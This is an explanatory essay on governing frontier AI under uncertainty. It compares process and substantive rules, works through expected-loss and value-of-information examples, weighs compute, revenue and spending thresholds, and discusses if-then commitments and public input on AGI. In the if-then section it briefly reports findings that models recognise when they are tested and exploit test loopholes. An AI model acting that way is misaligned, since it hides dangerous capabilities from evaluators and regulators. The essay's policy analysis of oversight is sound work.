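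Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 goals, such as registering models, reporting incidents and documenting how to shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of these and the US met one, though California and New York have since legislated for several more.

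They probably take the burdens too lightly. Registering a model only adds some paperwork, but an outside risk assessment of every frontier system takes skilled people and access to trade secrets. The distinction also helps little with the hardest decisions, such as whether to stop a training run, because those are substantive.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject policy based on forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that probabilities of an AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record nor a precise model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against "the false comfort of prediction"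 in a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology.

They want governments to build resilience instead, so that society can absorb a shock and recover. Many of the measures they suggest would help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, better defences against cyberattacks, whistleblower protection and more technical staff in government. They also cautiously favour open models and more competition, though they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

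Their best argument concerns legitimacy. They say the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government requires a licence to train a model because its advisers put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, it can offer little justification to a developer who puts the risk at 0.1%.

Chan and colleagues give a reason not to rely on resilience alone. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person, so AI could speed up the attack more than the defence. Legal and physical safeguards can also take years to set up. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that defences should come first, but they do not show that defences would be ready in time if AI improved very suddenly.

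All these writers support more transparency, and most of them explicitly want incident reporting or protection for whistleblowers. They disagree much more about restrictions.

### A decision with numbers

As an invented example, suppose a government is considering a rule that would cost $8 billion. There is a 20% chance of a harm that would cost $100 billion, and the rule would avert 60% of that harm.

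Without the rule, the expected loss is 20% of 100, or 20. With it, the country pays 8 for certain and still has a 20% chance of losing the remaining 40, so the expected loss is 8 plus 20% of 40, or 16. The government should adopt the rule.

The rule saves 60 if the harm occurs, so its expected savings exceed its cost of 8 when the chance of harm is above 8 ÷ 60, or 13.3%. An official who puts the chance at 20% and one who puts it at 40% can therefore agree on the rule without settling which estimate is right.

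This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the chance were below 13.3%, even if nobody in it will name a figure. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that the other inputs are guesses too. If the rule averted only 40% of the harm, the break-even chance would rise to 20%, and the case for adopting it would disappear.

### What it is worth to find out

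Now suppose the government could learn for certain, before deciding, whether the harm is coming. There is an 80% chance that it is not, in which case the government skips the rule and loses nothing. Otherwise it adopts the rule and loses 8 + 40 = 48. The expected loss is 20% of 48, or 9.6.

That is 6.4 less than the 16 it would lose by adopting the rule straight away, so the information is worth at most 6.4. All of the gain comes from avoiding a loss of 8 in the four cases out of five where the rule is unnecessary.

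Reporting duties never provide certainty. Consider instead an independent test that gives a warning 70% of the time when the harm is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. If the government adopts the rule only after a warning, there are three ways to lose money:

- It pays 8 for the rule in the 30% of cases with a warning, which adds 2.4 to the expected loss.
- In 14% of cases the warning is correct and the country still loses 40, which adds 5.6.
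- In 6% of cases the harm comes without a warning and the country loses 100, which adds 6.

The total is 14, so the test is worth 2. Its value depends heavily on what the government believed beforehand.

| Chance of harm before the test | Best choice without more evidence | Most that certainty is worth | What the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No rule | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 20% | Rule | 6.4 | 2.0 |
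| 50% | Rule | 4.0 | 0 |

The test is useless to a government that initially puts the chance of harm at 50%. If the test gives no warning, that estimate falls only to 27%, still well above the 13.3% threshold, so the government would adopt the rule anyway.

Before creating a reporting duty, an official should ask which decisions the reports could change. A figure for how much AI research a company has automated could change several, and its total value is the sum of its value to each, whereas a quarterly summary without figures may change none. Officials who start at 5% and 20% disagree about the rule, but both should be willing to pay for a cheap and informative report.

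Delay reduces the value of learning the truth. If the truth takes two years to emerge and a rule adopted then would avert only 40% of the harm, the expected loss from waiting is 13.6, and the information is worth 2.4 instead of the 6.4 it would be worth without the delay. If the late rule would avert less than 28% of the harm, the government does better to act now than to wait.

It could also adopt the rule now and repeal it if it proves unnecessary. If repeal after two years saved half the cost, the expected loss would be 12.8, which is lower than the expected loss from waiting. This works only if legislators repeal the rule, and they often leave old laws in place. An expiry date would help, because they would then have to vote to keep the rule.

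### Whom should a law cover?

California's SB 53 has the same two tiers as New York's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes them as frontier developers, defined by a compute threshold, and large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers in both tiers must publish a transparency report on their models, whereas under the EU's similar rules information goes to regulators.

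The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer takes on extra duties.

| What triggers the law | Figure | Main advantage | Who can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations in California and New York, 10^25 in the EU | Developers can predict it before training | Developers of unusually efficient models |
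| Revenue | $500 million a year in California and New York | Accountants already check it | Well-funded developers with little to sell |
| Spending | $100 million on training compute in New York's original bill | Doesn't depend on having customers | Developers that move costs to another budget |
| Official designation | None needed | Regulators can use any evidence | Developers the regulator hasn't noticed |

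Compute has a practical advantage over the other tests. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that training takes a lot of planning, so a developer should know in advance that it will cross the threshold. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But outside estimates of compute are too rough to enforce the threshold, so a regulator needs the company's own figures. The high end of the estimate for Colossus 2 was eleven times the low end, a wider gap than the one between the European and Californian thresholds.

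DeepSeek's models are the best-known evidence against relying on compute. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests.

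Cheaper computing causes the opposite problem, because the threshold then covers companies far behind the leaders. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the EU's threshold at tens of millions of euros. On the assumptions used for Colossus 2 and a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the same training would now cost about $10 million, and the whole site could finish it in about seven hours.

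The EU has ways to correct both errors. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can try to show that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* (Mishcon de Reya) begins with the model's parameters, data and compute, and the Act's full list also includes how many people and businesses use the model.

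Revenue is easier to check than compute, and counting affiliates' revenue brings in developers such as the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. But a revenue test leaves a gap for well-funded companies without customers. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. It falls into that gap if it has trained a model using 10^26 operations and still sells nothing, but outsiders don't know whether it has trained such a model.

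A spending test would close that gap, but it matters which spending counts. At the same assumed prices, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $95 million, so New York's original test of $100 million would have covered roughly the same models as the compute threshold. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 seems to have gone to experiments and unreleased models. Total spending on AI research would therefore be a better measure of what a company can do internally than the cost of its largest run.

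The evidence on internal use supports applying most duties to companies instead of individual models. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but that is no reason to reduce OpenAI's duties. The EU already regulates some technology companies this way. In 2023 it designated six as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, which gives them duties because of their size and position.

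The right threshold also depends on how burdensome the duty is. A government could require registration and incident reports from any company that passes either a compute or a research-spending threshold, because including a company by mistake mostly creates unnecessary paperwork. Audits and limits on internal use are far more burdensome, so the capability test suggested by Chan and colleagues is a better fit for them, provided companies can contest the finding.

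A law must also define which harms it covers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reports that California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators could weaken the law by raising those thresholds, even if it still applied to the same companies.

### If-then rules

In their 2024 statement, Bommasani and his co-authors asked for a blueprint matching possible future conditions to policy responses. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment, an idea associated with METR and the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Such a commitment requires certain safeguards to be in place if a model has a certain capability.

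People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on an if-then rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own development gives up little by accepting strict rules that apply only if it does. Deciding early also saves time. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, and they suggest preparing responses such as pausing particular research workloads, limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or moving automated research onto networks with no internet connection.

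Adopting the rule only after a warning is an if-then rule. With a 20% chance of harm, this policy had an expected loss of 14, compared with 16 for adopting the rule at once and 20 for never adopting it.

That result depends on honest reporting. If the company runs the test itself and hides half of the correct warnings, the government hears about 35% of real cases instead of 70%. The expected loss then rises to 17.6, which is higher than the loss from adopting the rule at the start. The test has to catch at least 51% of real cases to be better than adopting the rule immediately.

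So far, companies have judged for themselves whether most of these conditions have been met, and Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause shows that a company can also change what it promised to do if they were. Even an honest company may not know whether a condition has been met. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when researchers are testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

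Governments can reduce the problem by choosing what happens when the evidence is unclear. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A law could make this the default by requiring safeguards unless a company shows that its model is below the threshold. The safeguards will sometimes be unnecessary, so this approach suits measures that are fairly inexpensive and easy to remove.

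The government could also give the decision to someone outside the company. In the EU, according to Article 51 as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, a scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Commission then decides whether to designate the model. That separates the people who assess the evidence from the officials who must answer for the decision. The panel still needs access to unreleased models, and the Commission can ignore its alerts. A stronger version would make the response automatic unless officials published their reasons for rejecting the alert.

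Regulators who adopt if-then rules should keep the power to act when none of the listed conditions has occurred, because the rules may leave out important conditions that nobody foresaw. For example, few people writing such a rule in 2025 would have thought to include a thousand agents sharing a message board.

### Public say over AGI

Evidence about projects also bears on the ethical question of whether people outside the companies should have a say in how AGI is built, or in whether it is built at all. In the 2020 survey, the most common stated goal was to benefit humanity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think that building this technology carries no risk, but he also calls building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance. He expects that an AI able to develop its own successor would transform the economy and the wider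 world.

The case for giving the public a say in AI development depends mainly on the risk that developers impose on others. A goal of helping everyone isn't enough by itself, since a medical researcher can try to cure a disease without holding a referendum. But patients can refuse the treatment, while nobody can opt out of a disaster caused by AI or a labour market transformed by it. Developers' stated goals add something to the case, because people disagree about what would benefit humanity, and a company that decides alone does so without their agreement. Some would accept a greater risk for faster medical progress, for example, and others would rather keep their jobs.

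The evidence on ownership makes this more pressing. Alphabet's two founders can outvote all its other shareholders, and four of Anthropic's seven co-founders can probably decide most of its shareholder votes. Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could make existing checks on power useless, because those checks work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. If they are right, the public would need to have its say before an intelligence explosion happens.

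There are serious objections to public control. Most voters know little about AI, though they also know little about aircraft, and legislatures still decide how safe aircraft must be. Public control can also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite. Since most leading developers are American, the most likely form of public control would give the decision to the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

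These objections favour giving the public a say over a few large questions, such as how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, whether companies may let AI develop its successors without close human supervision, and how to share the gains. Engineers and regulators can handle the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require input from a wider range of stakeholders before a company continues to develop or deploy automated research systems.

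Companies have tried consultation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The participants had some influence over how one model behaved, but none over whether Anthropic trained a more powerful one, and Anthropic was free to ignore them. Ireland went further with its abortion law. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens considered the law in 2016 and 2017 and sent recommendations to parliament, and the country held a referendum in 2018. A similar assembly on AGI would need evidence from inside the companies, and the government would have to commit in advance to putting the assembly's recommendations to a vote.
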